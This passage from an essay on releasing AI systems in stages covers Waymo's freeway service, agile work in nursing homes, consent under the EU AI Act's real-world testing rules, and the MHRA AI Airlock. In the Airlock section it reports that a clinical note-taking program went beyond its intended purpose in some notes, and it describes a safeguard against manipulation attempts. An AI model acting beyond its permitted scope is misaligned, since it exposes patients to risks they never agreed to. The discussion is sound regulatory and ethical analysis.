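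#### Waymo's freeway release

Waymo met several of the conditions when it opened freeways to the public in November 2025. It had first carried employees, then selected riders, which limited the number of people exposed. California's DMV had issued the permits. Waymo could also withdraw from freeways without closing its city service, so neither the company nor its passengers were committed to freeway travel.

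The return to freeways in July 2026 went less well. Waymo could have satisfied the first condition by testing its repair at many more roadworks with trained drivers before carrying passengers again. When the fault came back, Waymo continued freeway rides until the DMV banned them, even though it could have stopped them within a day.

Road workers, standing behind a row of cones, had the least protection. Unlike passengers, who chose the ride and got a faster trip, they got no such benefit, had no obvious say in the release and could avoid the risk only by leaving the job. Waymo says nobody was hurt in these incidents, but that does not make the distribution of risk fair. The company could have made it fairer by keeping driverless cars away from scheduled roadworks until tests showed that the repair worked.

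Here too, withdrawing a release cannot undo every harm it causes. Waymo can take its cars off a freeway in hours, but if one had killed a worker, nobody could have offered the family more than compensation.

### When participants cannot keep up with the changes

Frequent updates can burden people even when no single version injures them. Baez and Casati (2018), in *Agile Development for Vulnerable Populations*, describe building software for nursing home residents, their families and staff. The products were a tool for sharing memories, a personalised magazine and a system for passing information between staff and relatives. None made medical decisions, but the team still found it could not work in the usual agile way.

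Few nursing homes were willing to take part, and their staff were already working at full capacity. Even enthusiastic participants became less available over time. Repeated changes could disrupt people unused to change and make them less willing to continue. Mistakes also damaged trust, which was very hard to regain. Even giving someone the impression that the system would not suit them could do this, and reassuring them that the team would use their feedback did not always help.

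This reverses the usual reasoning behind a minimum viable product. Ries describes early adopters who forgive a poor first version and help improve the next. But a nursing-home resident may never try the next one, so each early version reduces the team's chance to learn.

Ethics approval is slow by agile standards too. Baez and Casati typically waited one to three months for committees at the university and the nursing homes, or two to six two-week sprints. They cite another team that needed four months for ethical approval and about six for recruitment while developing an app for people with diabetes. If every change to what participants see needs a new approval, a team must either stop iterating or show participants changes that haven't been approved.

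Baez and Casati recommend asking the committee to approve a structured plan that lists the likely results and what the team will do after each. Later requests are then small and usually handled faster. A predetermined change control plan works in much the same way. Baez and Casati also advise teams to observe people before showing them a prototype, and to use short sprints only with participants who can cope with them.

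Observation also puts staff at risk. They often bend procedures to help a resident, and they may lose their jobs if a researcher records this. A nurse who consents to a software study is unlikely to expect that risk.

The paper describes the team's own experience, has no comparison group, and does not measure how much the changes upset residents. But it gives good reason to doubt that a change is harmless just because the software is safer afterwards.

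### Consent to real-world tests in the EU

The EU AI Act deals with early exposure partly through consent. Articles 60 and 61 let a maker test a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, on real people before putting it on the market. The maker must send a test plan to the national authority for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test can last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more.

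Participants must give informed consent before they take part. The maker has to tell them the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted. The Act also requires the maker to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In law enforcement, the maker can run the test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the participants.

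These protections are strong for somebody who can easily say no, but a job applicant may not feel able to. The Act forbids penalties for withdrawing, but an applicant who is turned down cannot easily find out whether withdrawing was the reason. The time limit also restricts what a test can show. A borrower may repay for a year before defaulting, so a test of a credit model could end before its worst mistakes appear.

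Consent is even harder to get when a system affects everyone in a place. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components for managing road traffic. A city testing such software on its traffic lights could hardly get a signed form from every driver and pedestrian at a junction. The Act requires consent from people who "participate" in a test. If that includes everyone at the junction, the test is practically impossible, and if it doesn't, the city doesn't have to ask them. This problem led van de Poel to prefer democratic approval.

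When a team updates its system every two weeks, people who agreed to one version have not necessarily agreed to the next. An update that introduces a new purpose or a new kind of risk requires a new consent form, but one that only makes a screen faster does not. The team should decide before the test begins which kinds of changes will require new consent.

### Sandboxes and the AI Airlock

In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop or test products under a regulator's supervision and within agreed limits. Under the EU AI Act, the regulator and the company agree on a plan, and the regulator can suspend testing if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to other people. The protection from fines encourages companies to show regulators their problems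 early. Liability allows an injured person to claim compensation, but it does not give people a right to refuse the risk.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical devices that use AI, in April 2024 with a pilot of four products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more, chosen from 51 applications. Four of the seven took part only in simulation workshops, which exposed no patients. By contrast, Utah waived some of its rules for a service that real patients were using.

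The maker of TORTUS, a program that turns consultations into clinical notes, tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in silent mode under real conditions. The safeguard that removes invented content worked well in both settings. The safeguard that blocks attempts to manipulate the program greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the program.

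The shadow run also found signs that the program was going beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them. These are possible cases, not injuries, but 20% is still a lot. A program meant only to document a consultation might, for instance, produce something closer to a diagnosis, and a patient who agreed to software note-taking has not consented to that software influencing the diagnosis.

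With other products, patients' protection could change after release. MHRA reports that participants expected clinicians to check reliable software less carefully over time, and suggested tracking clinicians' review times and how much they edit. DeepX, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions, explored whether a change plan could reduce clinicians' confirmation of the tool's results in stages. Patients could lose this safeguard even if the model stayed the same. Regulators therefore need to treat a reduction in checking as seriously as a new model, and patients who consented to a checked result should be told about it.

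The Airlock lets a regulator and a company find weaknesses while few or no patients are at risk, but it provides much less evidence about harm in ordinary care. The seven case studies are the companies' own investigations, and the report is not formal guidance. An independent evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme, but satisfaction is weak evidence about patient safety. Products that do not qualify as medical devices fall outside the MHRA's powers, even though a wellness app can gradually start to interpret a user's blood tests. For the programme's third phase, the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page invites applications on monitoring devices after release and overseeing them throughout their use.
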